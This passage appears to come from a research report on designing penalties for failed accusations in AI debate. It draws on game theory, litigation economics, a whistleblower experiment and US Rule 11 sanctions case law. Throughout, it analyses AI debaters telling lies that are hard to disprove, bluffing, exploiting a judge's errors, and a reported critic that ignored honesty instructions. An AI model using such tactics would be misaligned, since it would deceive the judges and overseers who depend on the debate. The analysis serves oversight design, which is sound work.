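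The other way is to give spurious calls almost no chance of success. A second reader, who considered the weakness fatal, proposed letting the caller ask a yes-or-no question and win outright if the two opponents answered differently. Honest teammates should usually agree, so a spurious call would usually fail. However, a caller could choose a question so obscure and irrelevant to the debate that even honest teammates might well disagree. If each debate allowed only one cross-examination, a dishonest team might call it early to stop the honest team from using it.

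### How the accused debater responds

The accused debater is also learning, and it benefits when the penalty for failed accusations deters its opponent from accusing. Suppose it gains 1 point for a lie, unless the judge upholds an accusation, in which case it loses 2. It gains nothing for an honest statement, but still loses 2 if the judge wrongly upholds an accusation.

If the critic challenges every doubtful statement, a hard lie earns an average of 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 2 = −0.8. An honest statement also loses points, but fewer. It earns an average of −0.4, because the judge believes one false accusation in five. If the critic's penalty for a failed accusation rises to 2, the critic stops challenging hard lies, and each of them earns the full point. Easily shown lies remain risky, because the critic still makes an accusation when it is more than 62% confident. The higher penalty therefore gives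 the other debater a reason to tell lies that are hard to prove.

A milder penalty leaves some lying as well. If the critic challenged everything, its opponent would become honest and the critic would no longer gain by accusing, but if it then stopped, the opponent would start lying again. Game theorists call this an inspection game. When the critic cannot tell which doubtful statements are lies, the balance point is the share of lies at which it does equally well by accusing or staying silent. That share equals the confidence threshold in the table, so it rises with the penalty. At C = 0.5, lies make up 18% of doubtful statements that are easy to check and 33% of those that are hard to check. At C = 1, the shares are 40% and 75%.

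Fewer accusations also mean less pressure on debaters to become somewhat more honest. When both debaters lie, the one that lies more blatantly will probably be the first to make a mistake its opponent can expose. Training can then favour the less dishonest debater, even though neither deserves to win. This depends on the opponent making the accusation and on the judge rewarding a correct accusation even about a minor point, which a debater caught in a lie will try to dismiss as irrelevant.

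If the penalty goes to the accused debater as a bonus, as it would in a zero-sum game, a debater could also gain by making true statements that look like lies and waiting for a false accusation.

### Penalties in models of litigation

Economists have studied the same decision in lawsuits, where the accuser is a plaintiff and the judge is a court that may get the case wrong. *Optimal Awards and Penalties When the Probability of Prevailing Varies Among Plaintiffs* (Polinsky and Rubinfeld, 1993) considers a plaintiff who receives an award x after winning, pays a penalty y after losing, and spends c on the trial either way. The plaintiff sues when the chance of winning exceeds (y + c)/(x + y). If the trial is free, this threshold becomes y/(x + y), which is C/(R + C) with the award as R and the penalty as C.

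They ask how to deter people from causing harm while spending as little as possible on trials. In their example, an injurer is equally likely to harm either of two people, one with a 30% chance of winning in court and the other with an 80% chance. A trial costs each side $20,000. If the award is $100,000 and there is no penalty for losing, either victim would sue. If the award is $174,000 and the penalty is $46,000, a victim with a 30% chance of winning only breaks even, so the weaker one gains nothing by suing, while the stronger one still sues. The injurer expects to pay $75,000 per injury under both rules, but the expected cost of trials per injury falls from $40,000 to $20,000.

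The weaker plaintiff in this example is a real victim, which undercuts the apparent case for larger rewards and larger penalties for accusers in a debate. Polinsky and Rubinfeld explain that plaintiffs' chances may differ because one kept a receipt and another did not. The weaker plaintiff's suit is therefore a hard legitimate challenge, and the new rule saves money by deterring it.

In the example, that loss does not weaken deterrence, because the injurer cannot choose whom to harm. Under the original rule, harming the weaker plaintiff costs the injurer an average of $50,000, and harming the stronger one costs $100,000. Under the new rule, the figures are zero and $150,000, so an injurer who could choose would harm only the weaker plaintiff, who has no receipt. A debater can choose which lies to tell, so the average deterrent that makes the rule attractive in court would do little against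 a debater that has learned which of its statements are hardest to disprove.

Polinsky and Rubinfeld also set aside fairness and limits on what people can pay. Without such limits, their reasoning favours making both the award and the penalty as high as possible. They acknowledge that this is open to the same criticism as theories that recommend enormous fines, which is that authorities hardly ever impose them.

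Courts can also spare plaintiffs with reasonable cases by looking at how badly they lost. Bebchuk and Chang (1994), in *An Analysis of Fee-Shifting Based on the Margin of Victory*, model a court that observes the strength of a case with random error, so a weak case may win and a strong one may lose. They call a suit frivolous if the plaintiff believes it does not deserve to win, and meritorious if the plaintiff believes it does. They show that no rule based only on who won can always encourage meritorious suits and discourage frivolous ones. If trials are cheap compared with the amount at stake, people gamble on bad cases, and if trials are expensive, people abandon good ones. Rasmusen finds that plaintiffs bring meritless suits when they expect court errors, whether predictable or unpredictable.

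Bebchuk and Chang propose making the plaintiff pay the defendant's costs only after losing by a wide margin. A plaintiff who loses badly is less likely to have believed in the case than one who loses narrowly. Suppose $100 is at stake, each side spends $40, and the court's error is equally likely to take any value between −10 and 10 on some scale of merit. A plaintiff whose case is exactly borderline has an even chance of winning and expects to receive $50.

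If each side pays its own costs, the borderline plaintiff expects to gain $10, so some plaintiffs with slightly worse cases will also sue. If every losing plaintiff must also pay the defendant's $40, the borderline plaintiff expects to spend $60 and lose $10 overall, so some plaintiffs with slightly better cases will not sue. In the model, the best rule for this example makes the plaintiff pay the defendant's costs only if the court scores the case more than 5 points below the borderline. This happens to the borderline plaintiff a quarter of the time, which adds an expected $10 to their own $40 in costs, so they break even and only plaintiffs with better cases sue.

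A debate with several votes already has a margin of this kind. In the DeepMind experiment, a critic that won three of the eight votes had presumably raised a more serious objection than one that won none, and a designer could penalise only the critic that won none. This would protect accusations that nearly succeed. It would do less for accusations like the one about the strain reading, because a critic that can't show what the generator knew may lose eight votes to none, the same score as a critic that made everything up. Bebchuk and Chang assume that the court's errors follow the same known pattern in every case. But a judge that systematically undervalues accusations of deliberate lying would need a more lenient margin for them, and somebody would have to measure how much more lenient.

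In their model, a penalty based on legal costs can be too small. If each side spends only $20 on the same $100 dispute, the borderline plaintiff expects to receive $50 and would pay at most $40, even if certain to bear both sides' costs, so no rule about who pays those costs can stop every frivolous suit. An AI debater can produce an accusation with almost no effort, so a penalty that only matched the effort of answering it would probably be too small as well.

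### A laboratory experiment with whistleblowers

These models assume that people respond to incentives as the arithmetic predicts. Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2020), in *Whistleblower Protection*, tested how real accusers respond when accusing becomes safer or more dangerous. They assigned each of 648 participants, almost all students at the University of Hamburg, to one of six versions of a 30-round workplace game.

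Four people took part in each round. An employer decided whether to break a rule, which gained the employer 50 points and hurt a bystander, who made no decisions. An employee chose in advance whether to report the employer if the rule was broken, and whether to do so if it wasn't. A prosecutor saw only whether there was a report and chose whether to investigate. An investigation always revealed the truth, and a guilty employer lost 60 points. The employer could then dismiss the employee, who would lose a wage of 40 points.

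Some employees were more productive than the replacement the employer could hire. Others were less productive, so the employer had a financial reason to dismiss them whatever they did. The versions of the game differed in whether a report protected the employee from dismissal. In two versions, the replacement was also no more productive than the less productive employees, which removed the financial reason to dismiss them.

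In the table, an employee's report is true if the employer has broken the rule and false if not.

| Protection from dismissal | True reports, less productive employees | False reports, less productive employees | True reports, more productive employees | False reports, more productive employees | Reports that prosecutors investigated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 23% | 64% | 14% | 93% |
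| After any report | 97% | 81% | 89% | 38% | 65% |
| If the prosecutor investigates | 90% | 72% | 81% | 27% | 79% |
| Only if the investigation finds misconduct | 92% | 19% | 80% | 5% | 79% |
| None, with a weaker replacement | 48% | 6% | 52% | 5% | 94% |
| After any report, with a weaker replacement | 95% | 61% | 92% | 48% | 65% |

The two versions without protection come closest to measuring the effect of a cost. In the original version, employers dismissed 97% of the less productive employees who stayed silent and 99% of those who reported, so reporting added almost no risk. Accusing is similarly low-risk for a debater that is going to lose anyway. With the weaker replacement, employers dismissed 18% of the silent employees and 77% of those who reported. This added risk cut false reports by about three-quarters, from 23% to 6%, and true reports by more than a third, from 76% to 48%.

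Some of that drop must have another cause. Employers dismissed roughly 30% of the more productive employees who reported in both versions, yet these employees' true reports fell from 64% to 52% and their false reports from 14% to 5%. If the unknown cause affected everyone equally, the added risk still reduced true reports by about 16 percentage points and false ones by about 8.

Protecting everyone who made a report increased true reports, but four in five of the less productive employees now made false ones, because a report saved their jobs. The share of reports that were true fell from 71% to 58%. Prosecutors became less willing to investigate, and 38% of misconduct went undetected, compared with 29% when nobody had protection. Misconduct did not fall significantly.

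The prosecutors' threshold, C/(R + C), was 20/30, because investigating a report rather than ignoring it gained them 10 points if the employer was guilty and lost them 20 if not. On these payoffs, they should have investigated only if more than two-thirds of reports were true. A share of 71% is above that threshold and a share of 58% is below it. Prosecutors did not follow the rule exactly. When protection depended on finding misconduct, 76% of reports were true, but prosecutors investigated only 79% of all reports, a smaller share than when nobody had protection. Mechtenberg and colleagues conclude that false reports cannot fully explain the prosecutors' reluctance, and suggest that prosecutors may underestimate how informative a report is once protection exists.

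The version that protected only employees whose reports proved correct had the best combination of results. Compared with protection after any investigation, it cut false reports from 72% to 19% among the less productive employees and from 27% to 5% among the others, while true reports hardly changed. It did this by removing the benefit of a false report, without penalising failure. It worked because the investigation never made a mistake once a prosecutor decided to look (s = 1 and f = 0 in the earlier notation). Mechtenberg and colleagues caution that it is not a policy recommendation, since real whistleblowers may wait years for a court to confirm what they reported.

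The experiment also differs from a debate in that employers dismissed people for making a report, whether or not an investigation had supported it. The results therefore measure the effect of risking dismissal for any accusation. A penalty that spared accusers whose reports proved correct would presumably have deterred fewer true reports, at least with investigations this reliable.

### Where trained debaters depart from the model

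The threshold formula treats the debater's confidence as fixed, but the debater can raise or lower it by checking. *Modeling Frivolous Suits* (Bone, 1997) makes a similar criticism of earlier models of litigation. Most of them covered plaintiffs who knew their suits were frivolous and neglected plaintiffs who filed without investigating. A critic that objects to a proof without working through the algebra is like the plaintiffs those models neglected.

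A short extension of the formula shows how the penalty affects checking. Suppose the critic can spend k to find out for certain whether its accusation is true. If it checks, it avoids making the accusation when it is false, which happens with probability 1 − p. Checking is then better than accusing blindly if

k < (1 − p)(C − f(R + C)).

With R = 1, f = 0.2 and p = 0.5, a penalty of 1 makes it worth spending up to 0.3 to check for a lie that is easy to prove. With a penalty of 0.25, it is worth spending nothing. That was the smallest penalty that stopped deliberate bluffs, so a critic that knows an accusation is false will keep quiet, but one that hasn't checked will still accuse. A designer who wants critics to check their accusations therefore needs a higher penalty than one who only wants to prevent deliberate bluffs.

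But penalties can discourage critics from searching for hard lies as well as from making accusations about them. At a penalty of 1, a critic that is 50% confident of the hard lie would stay silent if it didn't check. If it checks and finds that the accusation is true, its expected gain from making it is only 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. It has an even chance of finding this, so checking is worth at most 0.1 to it.

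The judge's error rates can also change during training. The critic learns which accusations the judge believes, so f, the share of bluffs the judge believes, tends to rise for the accusations the critic uses most. The penalty needed to stop a known bluff is Rf/(1 − f). With R = 1, it grows from 0.25 when the judge believes a fifth of bluffs to 1 when the judge believes half, and to 4 when the judge believes four-fifths. A penalty of 4 would also prevent the hard accusation in the example, which a debater who is certain makes only when the penalty is below 1.5. A penalty set at the start of training could therefore be far too small by the end, and designers could have no safe way to increase it.

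A debater may also make several accusations in one debate. If each bluff has a 20% chance of success, independent of the others, the chance that at least one of five works is 67%. Suppose a single success earns the full reward of 1, and the debater receives a penalty of 1 only if every bluff fails. The debater then loses 0.6 on average by bluffing once, but gains 0.34 on average by bluffing five times. The penalty therefore has to apply to each failed accusation, which requires the judge to rule on each one and not just name a winner.

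The model also assumes that the debater knows how confident it should be. Suppose a debater is 90% confident in its hard accusations, but only 60% of them are true. At a penalty of 1, it accuses because its confidence is above the 75% threshold. But the judge upholds only 44% of these accusations, so the debater loses an average of 0.12 per accusation. Training would push it to accuse less often, and unless it learned to tell its true accusations from its false ones, it would stop making both. Designers could instead ask the debater for its confidence and score that directly.

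A trained debater learns which accusations to make by making them and being rewarded or penalised, not by calculating a threshold. Once it stops making hard accusations, it gets no further evidence about how the judge would rule on them. If the designers later reduce the penalty or install a better judge, the debater may still avoid hard accusations, because it would have to make some to learn that the outcomes had changed.

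## How do American courts deal with groundless requests for sanctions?

Federal courts in the United States can penalise lawyers for making groundless claims. From 1983 to 1993, courts had to penalise every violation they found, and the other side risked little by asking for a penalty. By 1987, judges were complaining that many of these requests were themselves unjustified. Debaters could likewise make groundless complaints if they were rewarded for persuading the judge that an opponent had accused them in bad faith.

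The penalties, called sanctions, come from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which govern civil lawsuits. A lawsuit is itself an accusation by a plaintiff against a defendant, for example that an employer fired someone unlawfully. A defendant who asks for sanctions makes a second accusation, that the plaintiff had no proper grounds for the first. Plaintiffs can also ask for sanctions, for instance over a groundless defence.

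### What a lawyer certifies

The U.S. Code's *Rules of Civil Procedure* contain the text of Rule 11 and notes by the Advisory Committee on Civil Rules, which drafts it. A lawyer must sign every paper that goes to the court. By presenting it, the lawyer certifies four things, to the best of their knowledge and after a reasonable inquiry:

- The paper has no improper purpose, such as harassment or delay.
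- Its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing the law.
- Its factual claims have evidence behind them, or will probably have it after further investigation if the lawyer has marked them as claims of that kind.
- Its denials fit the evidence, or rest on a reasonable belief or a lack of information that the lawyer openly acknowledges.

These duties still apply. Florida Justice's *Fed. R. Civ. P. 11*, a law firm's summary last checked against the official text in May 2026, describes the same certification.

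The lawyer does not certify that the claim will succeed. In summary judgment, a court rejects a claim without a trial because the evidence could not support a verdict for the side making it. The committee explains that even a party that loses this way may have had enough evidence to satisfy Rule 11. In the footbridge case, the critic could not prove that the generator knew about the later strain reading. But if the generator had quoted from the page with that reading, the critic would have had evidence for its charge, and a rule like Rule 11 would not punish it for losing.

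The test is also objective. Before 1983, sanctions depended on whether the lawyer had acted in bad faith. Since then, courts have asked what the lawyer could reasonably have believed when submitting the paper. They are supposed to avoid hindsight and to consider how much time the lawyer had and whether the lawyer had to rely on the client for the facts. Sincerity is no defence for a patently frivolous argument, because the committee wanted to rule out what it called the "empty-head pure-heart" justification. A court may still punish deliberate misconduct more severely than carelessness.

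An objective test would suit AI debate in one respect, because the judge would not have to work out what the accuser believed. But the judge would have to know what a careful debater would have found. A judge that cannot follow the load calculation for the footbridge cannot tell whether the critic should have seen that the calculation was right.

### How mandatory sanctions encouraged groundless requests

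The committee rewrote Rule 11 in 1983 because it thought that the old version had failed to deter abuse and that judges were reluctant to use it. The new version said that courts "shall impose" a sanction on anyone who violated the rule. The sanction could include the other side's legal costs.

This gave lawyers a reason to ask for sanctions even when the request would probably fail. If a request takes $500 worth of a lawyer's time and could bring in $11,000, it is worth making when the chance of success is above about 5%. Many courts also let lawyers include the request in another motion (a formal request for a ruling), which reduced the cost further. A court could punish a groundless request under the same rule, but a party whose request merely failed would usually pay only its own costs.

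In a 1987 case, the Ethyl Corporation asked for $11,000 in sanctions over a lawsuit by Albert Gaiardo, who had worked there for almost sixteen years. Gaiardo claimed that the company had dismissed him for refusing to falsify quality control documents and had not given him the warnings that its employee handbook required. The trial court ruled for the company because handbooks were not contracts under Pennsylvania law and an exception for dismissals that violate public policy did not cover him. The company requested sanctions more than two months later, arguing that settled law had ruled out the lawsuit and that Gaiardo had sued to harass it.

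Judge Weis, writing for the appeals court in *Gaiardo v. Ethyl Corporation* (1987), rejected both arguments. Four days before Gaiardo sued, a Pennsylvania court had described the law on dismissal as close to changing, and other employees had won preliminary rulings. The company had also claimed that, according to a leading case, refusing to falsify quality control records "is not a violation of the public policy of Pennsylvania". Weis explained that the judges in that case had only declined to create a new right to sue. Nothing in the record supported the allegation of harassment.

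In its request, the company misdescribed a precedent and made an unsupported accusation about motive, but the court did not make it pay Gaiardo's costs of responding. Weis warned that some lawyers were using Rule 11 for "intimidation and harassment" and that courts could sanction them without waiting for a motion. He added that he did not mean the lawyers in this case.

He also mentioned a case in which a defendant answered a lawsuit with a frivolous counterclaim for $4 million in punitive damages. The court ordered the defendant to explain why it should not face sanctions for trying to scare the plaintiff into dropping the suit. A counter-accusation like this can deter an honest accuser even if it has no chance of succeeding, because responding to it is expensive.

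### How many requests were groundless?

*Special issue on Rule 11* (1991) summarises research by the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency. In November 1990, the Center sent a questionnaire to all 751 federal district judges, and 564 completed it. The researchers also searched the records of 55,328 cases in five court districts and found 980 with Rule 11 activity. They chose these districts because their computerised records were easy to search, so the results may not represent the whole country.

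The table shows the results by district. The second column gives an estimate of how many cases would involve Rule 11 within about three years of filing, or within 22 months for Eastern Michigan. The last four columns give the percentage of rulings that went against each group.

| District | Cases expected to involve Rule 11 | Rulings that imposed sanctions | Plaintiffs' side | Defendants' side | Civil rights plaintiffs with lawyers | All other litigants and cases |
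|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 2.2% | 44 of 168 | 35% | 5% | 7% | 28% |
| District of Columbia | 2.0% | 22 of 109 | 27% | 12% | 12% | 22% |
| Northern Georgia | 2.0% | 42 of 167 | 34% | 7% | 17% | 28% |
| Eastern Michigan | 2.4% | 41 of 134 | 35% | 22% | 26% | 32% |
| Western Texas | 3.1% | 56 of 191 | 36% | 23% | 23% | 33% |

Judges imposed sanctions in 205 of the 769 rulings (about 27%). Most of the rulings were on requests from the other side, though courts had raised a few of the issues themselves. The median award to the other side ranged from $1,000 in Eastern Michigan to $3,776 in the District of Columbia. Courts never ruled on 15% to 36% of requests, depending on the district, even though they had settled the underlying dispute or closed the case.

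Judges imposed no sanctions in 73% of rulings, but some of those failed requests may not have been groundless, because the lawyer might have had good reason to think that the other side had broken the rule. The best evidence about groundless requests comes from judges' estimates, which the Center published in two forms. *Rule 11*, the final report on the study by Wiggins, Willging and Stienstra, says that 38% of judges considered half or more of the requests groundless. The published summary says that 31% thought "many or most" were. The two figures may group the answers differently, but either way about a third of judges thought that groundless requests were common. According to the summary, 95% thought that at least some were groundless.

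Requests also worsened relations between lawyers. Of the 483 judges who answered a question on this, half said that a request usually made the opposing lawyers more contentious, and 8% said that it usually calmed them. Requests had less effect on settlements. According to the Center's corrected figures, 20.3% of 429 judges thought that requests usually made settlement harder, 11.0% thought they usually encouraged it, and the rest saw mixed effects or none.

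Despite these problems, 81% of judges considered the rule's overall effect positive, and 80% wanted to keep it unchanged. But only 23% rated it "very effective" at controlling groundless litigation, compared with 51% for prompt rulings on motions to dismiss. This suggests that debate judges should reject a baseless accusation as soon as they can. Prompt rejection may not be enough in a debate, however, because an AI critic can make another accusation with almost no effort, whereas a plaintiff whose case is dismissed has already spent money on it.

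Judges also imposed sanctions at very different rates. In Arizona, one judge did so in none of their rulings, another in 11% and a third in 57%. The researchers did not establish why, and the judges may have handled different kinds of requests. If some judges were simply stricter than others, lawyers could not easily have known which claims would be penalised. A debater trained with only the strictest of these judges could learn to withhold accusations that the others would allow.

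### Did the penalty deter legitimate claims?

The 1983 committee wrote that it did not intend the rule to "chill an attorney's enthusiasm or creativity". Critics thought the rule had this effect, especially in civil rights cases, where lawyers often ask courts to extend the law.

The Federal Judicial Center found that sanctions issues came up more often in civil rights cases than in cases overall. It expected them in 3.6% to 6.9% of civil rights cases, depending on the district, and in 2.0% to 3.1% of all cases. But requests against civil rights plaintiffs who had lawyers succeeded less often than other requests in all five districts, although the Center considers some of these differences too small to be meaningful. Courts imposed many of the sanctions in civil rights cases on defendants or on people who represented themselves.

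One of the researchers, Thomas Willging, read the files of every civil rights case in the sample that had led to sanctions. He concluded that judges had not punished any good-faith arguments for changing the law. In a case he considered typical, a man sued the police for entering his apartment after an anonymous caller reported that someone was beating a woman there. The court ordered the man and his lawyer to pay $6,000 because they had not adequately researched the law. It later cancelled the lawyer's share to avoid discouraging other civil rights lawyers, but still made the client pay under a different law.

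Willging's reading is evidence about what judges punished, but it can't show how many claims lawyers never filed. The survey has a similar weakness, because judges see only the cases that people bring. Only 5% of 503 judges said that the rule had impeded the law's development. One judge suspected that lawyers had become less willing to push for changes in the law but was "not in a position to prove this". The researchers acknowledged that lawyers might see the rule's effects differently, and the American Judicature Society was surveying lawyers at the time.

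Some lawyers had reason to be cautious, because courts did sometimes punish good claims. The Center found 69 published appeals court decisions from 1984 to 1989 that overturned sanctions. In 19% of these, or about 13 cases, the appeals court did so because the lower court had penalised a claim or defence that turned out to have merit. Published decisions are not a representative sample, so they don't show how common such mistakes were. But a lawyer who heard about even a few of them might well have dropped a difficult case.

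The rule also affected accusers and deniers differently. In all five districts, judges sanctioned the plaintiff's side at a higher rate than the defendant's. In the survey, 10% to 15% of judges thought that the rule did nothing to deter groundless complaints, while 29% thought the same about groundless denials. These gaps could reflect real differences in how often each side misbehaved. Still, a debate designer who penalised false accusations but not false denials would give the generator an advantage, because it could safely call every accusation baseless while the critic risked a penalty each time it made one.

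### What changed in 1993

The committee decided that some of the criticism had merit, though it was often exaggerated. It found that the rule had hurt plaintiffs more than defendants, occasionally caused problems for people with new legal arguments, and gave people little reason to abandon a claim after learning that it was wrong. The 1993 amendments were meant to discourage groundless claims while reducing the number of requests for sanctions.

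Courts can now choose whether to impose sanctions, and any sanction must be no heavier than necessary to deter similar conduct. Monetary penalties should ordinarily go to the court. Under the 1983 version, between 70% and 93% of sanctions orders in the five districts included a payment to the other side. A court can still order such a payment when deterrence requires it, but lawyers can no longer count on receiving one.

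Debate designers could do something similar by deducting a penalty from the accuser's reward without adding it to the opponent's. The opponent would then gain nothing by provoking false accusations.

Another change requires lawyers to request sanctions in a separate motion that describes exactly what the other side did wrong. The committee says lawyers should not use these motions for minor violations, to pressure opponents into settling, or to make them give up claims that are fairly debatable.

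#### The safe harbour

A lawyer who wants sanctions must send the motion to the other side at least 21 days before filing it with the court. If the other side withdraws or corrects the challenged claim within that period, which the committee calls a safe harbour, the lawyer can't file the motion. Under the old rule, people sometimes kept doubtful claims because they feared that withdrawing them would look like an admission of guilt.

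The payoffs from the previous section, a gain of R for a successful accusation and a loss of C for a failed one, show why they might have done so. Suppose a debater realises, after its opponent replies, that its accusation is probably false. If it would also lose C by withdrawing, it has no reason to withdraw, because it can't lose more by persisting and might still gain R. If withdrawing carries no penalty, the debater persists only if its chance of success is still above C/(R + C).

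But free withdrawal also makes bluffing safer. Suppose that R and C are both 1 and the judge believes one bluff in five. Without a safe harbour, a bluff loses an average of 0.6. With one, if the debater can tell from the opponent's reply whether the judge will believe a bluff, it can withdraw the four in five that would fail and gain an average of 0.2 per bluff.

Charging a small fee for withdrawal would solve this. At a fee of 0.25, the bluffer expects 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.25 = 0, so it no longer profits. A debater can still profit from accusations that are true but hard to prove. If the judge upholds such an accusation 60% of the time, the debater expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.5. It would accuse even if the penalty for persisting and losing were 2, which would have deterred it without a safe harbour. Real replies will be less informative than in this example, so honest accusers will benefit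 less.

Courts do not charge a fee for withdrawing a claim, but a lawyer who withdraws one has still spent time preparing it. An AI debater does not lose time in the same way, so allowing withdrawal without a penalty would be riskier in a debate than in court.

The safe harbour also works as a deadline for the side seeking sanctions. Several courts have rejected motions made after the judge had ruled on the disputed claim, because the other side could no longer withdraw it. The Ethyl Corporation sought sanctions more than two months after it had won, which would probably be too late today.

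#### Allegations that need more investigation

Sometimes a person has good reason to suspect something but can't confirm it without evidence that the other side holds. In a lawsuit, the parties can get such evidence through discovery, which requires each side to hand over documents and answer questions. Since 1993, lawyers have been able to make a factual allegation before they have evidence for it, as long as they specifically say that evidence will probably support it after further investigation.

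The committee warns that this does not allow lawyers to make claims without any basis. A lawyer must still investigate as far as is reasonable before making the allegation. If discovery produces no support, the lawyer must stop arguing the point but does not have to withdraw it formally.

This could help with accusations of lying, because a debater often can't get evidence of what its opponent believed. In the footbridge case, the critic could say, "The generator probably knew the strain reading was out of date, but I can't confirm it without seeing its private reasoning." Overseers with access to that reasoning could then check. Private reasoning may not reveal everything a model knows, so finding nothing there would not prove the critic wrong.

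The label is useful only if somebody investigates. Otherwise, a debater could mark all its accusations as provisional and never have to support any of them. The judge would also have to ignore a provisional accusation until evidence appeared, or a debater could win votes with a suspicion it never intended to prove.

#### Stopping the chain of counter-accusations

A motion for sanctions is itself a paper that a lawyer signs, so Rule 11 applies to it. If a defendant asks for sanctions without good reason, the plaintiff can ask for sanctions over that request. The defendant could then claim that the plaintiff's request was groundless, and in principle they could go on like this indefinitely.

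The 1993 version makes this less likely because a court deciding a sanctions motion may also order either side to pay the other's reasonable expenses for that motion. If the defendant's motion fails, the plaintiff can recover the cost of opposing it without filing another. The committee therefore expects that a counter-motion will "rarely be needed".

A failed request for sanctions will not necessarily be expensive, because the court awards expenses only "if warranted" and the award covers only the motion itself. Judges may also be reluctant to punish the side that complained. In one of the civil rights cases that Wiggins and colleagues examined, the judge found the requesting side's conduct as sanctionable as its target's but decided not to sanction that side. A defendant can also sue for malicious prosecution, which depends on malice and probable cause, but that means starting another case.

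A debate could use the same approach. Suppose the critic accuses the generator of inventing the May inspection, and the generator replies that the accusation is baseless. The judge could decide whether the inspection appears in the report and whether the critic had grounds for the accusation. These two findings would determine both debaters' rewards. The generator would not earn a separate reward for accusing the critic of bad faith, so it would have less reason to make counter-accusations like those in the DeepMind experiment.

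However, a single ruling also makes each mistake more harmful. If the judge can't find the evidence for a true accusation, the critic loses the dispute and may also be penalised for raising it. A judge could reduce this risk by penalising the critic only when confident that the accusation had no grounds, and leaving the rewards unchanged when unsure.

### When there is no chance to withdraw

The safe harbour applies only when the other side asks for sanctions. A court can start the process on its own by ordering a lawyer to explain why a paper did not violate the rule. Withdrawing the paper then no longer protects the lawyer from sanctions, although the court should take it into account.

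Judge Newman (2003) considered this situation in *In re Pennie & Edmonds*, a case that began with a trademark dispute over pasta sauce. The defendants said they had been using their label since 1993, and submitted a label and a printer's invoice as proof. But the label had a bar code that did not exist until at least 1998, and the invoice had a telephone area code introduced after 1993. The defendants then stopped relying on the documents.

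The law firm Pennie & Edmonds took over the defence and questioned one of the defendants, Frank Brija, who said that he had submitted a newer label by mistake and that the printer had reconstructed the invoice from memory without telling him. The firm soon had reason to doubt this. The newer label, which he said was similar to the original, carried a registration symbol for a trademark that was not registered until several years after 1993. The printer's lawyer also said that the printer had done no business with the defendants at the time. Brija insisted that his account was true, and the firm submitted his sworn statement.

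The trial judge ruled against the defendants and then started sanctions proceedings against the firm on his own initiative. He accepted that its lawyers had acted in good faith but found that they could not reasonably have believed Brija. As a sanction, he ordered the firm to send his opinion to all its lawyers.

A majority of the appeals court cancelled the sanction. Newman argued that the objective test is fair when lawyers have a chance to reconsider and withdraw a paper. He thought that without that chance, cautious lawyers would hold back evidence they honestly considered plausible, for fear that a judge would later call their belief unreasonable. He preferred to let the other side test doubtful evidence through cross-examination. A court that starts sanctions proceedings when it is too late to withdraw the paper can therefore sanction the lawyer only if it finds bad faith. Newman left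 open what standard should apply when a court acts early enough for the lawyer to correct the paper.

Judge Underhill disagreed. He pointed out that Rule 11 sets one standard of reasonableness and makes no exception for proceedings that a court starts. The majority had relied on a committee note saying that courts would ordinarily act on their own only in situations "akin to a contempt of court". Newman took this to mean that courts should apply the contempt standard, which requires bad faith, while Underhill read it as a prediction that courts would rarely use the power. He also warned that the decision would encourage lawyers to investigate less, because those who had not looked into the facts could claim good faith.

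Underhill seems to have the stronger textual argument, since the rule's standard of conduct does not mention who starts the proceedings. Newman's concern about withheld evidence still matters to designers, who can choose their own rules. In the basic version of the DeepMind experiment, the critic spoke only once and could not withdraw an accusation after hearing a reply. Newman's reasoning would support either adding another round or penalising only bad faith.

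But a penalty limited to bad faith would give a critic little reason to check its accusations, as Underhill warned. In *Pennie & Edmonds*, the firm escaped punishment because the trial judge had accepted that its lawyers were sincere, even though he thought their belief was unreasonable. A debate judge would have even less evidence of sincerity. One workable compromise would be to treat a fabricated quotation as sufficient proof of bad faith.

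### Would these rules work for AI debaters?

Rule 11 relies on judges who know the law and can demand evidence, and on appeals courts that can correct their mistakes. Debate uses weaker judges, so its designers can borrow the procedures around the test of reasonable inquiry more easily than the test itself. A weak judge can give a debater time to withdraw, require it to say exactly what is wrong, and rule on an accusation and a counter-accusation together, but it may not be able to tell whether a debater's algebra was careless. For accusations that depend on difficult reasoning, designers may need to use a stronger judge or have the debaters divide the dispute into steps the weaker judge can check.

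Lawyers also respond to threats in ways that a trained model may not. Two-thirds of the judges in the 1990 survey had warned lawyers that a particular filing might lead to sanctions, and some considered the rule more useful as a threat than as a punishment. Lawyers have professional reputations to protect. DeepMind's critic learned to disregard its instructions to be honest, so a warning would probably have little effect on a critic like it unless ignoring the warning reduced its reward.

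A penalty that judges rarely apply therefore has to be larger in training. In the previous section's example, a penalty of 0.25 on every failed bluff stopped deliberate bluffing. If the judge were confident enough to penalise only one failed bluff in ten, the penalty would have to be 2.5 to have the same average effect.

This larger penalty would not necessarily deter more true accusations. If the judge also applied it to one in ten true accusations that failed, the average penalty for a failed true accusation would still be only 0.25. The advantage of Rule 11's approach is that a judge who looks at the accuser's evidence might penalise these accusations less often. If the judge penalised only one in fifty, the average would fall to 0.05, while bluffing would remain unprofitable. Designers would have to measure, on cases with known answers, whether AI judges can distinguish unsupported accusations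 from unsuccessful ones this well.

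## When does the law hold an accuser liable for a failed accusation?

Rule 11 deals with groundless claims inside the case where they arise. Sometimes a person who has defeated an accusation can also sue the accuser afterwards, for malicious prosecution. In this second case, the person originally accused has to prove five things:

- The accuser started the earlier case or caused someone else to start it.
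- The case ended in the accused person's favour.
- The accuser had no probable cause, meaning no adequate grounds.
- The accuser acted with malice.
- The accused person suffered damage, for example to their reputation, liberty or finances.

Losing the first case satisfies only the second requirement, so it is never enough for liability. Courts require more because people might stop reporting crimes or bringing disputes to court if every failure exposed them to a lawsuit, as the California Supreme Court explained in *Sheldon Appel Co. v. Albert & Oliker* (1989).

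Malicious prosecution began as a remedy for people who had faced criminal charges. Most American states extended it to civil lawsuits, where lawyers often call it wrongful use of civil proceedings. The requirements are similar, but probable cause differs slightly. A criminal accuser needs a suspicion strong enough for a reasonable person to believe the charge, while someone bringing a civil claim needs only a legally tenable case, even if it will probably lose. Some states also require an injury beyond the ordinary burden of defending a lawsuit, and an Oregon court counted 17 such states in 1977.

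A failed accusation can cause damage in a debate too. In the DeepMind experiment, a false accusation that swayed two of the judge's eight votes failed, but a generator with a correct solution still lost a quarter of its reward.

### What counts as a failed accusation?

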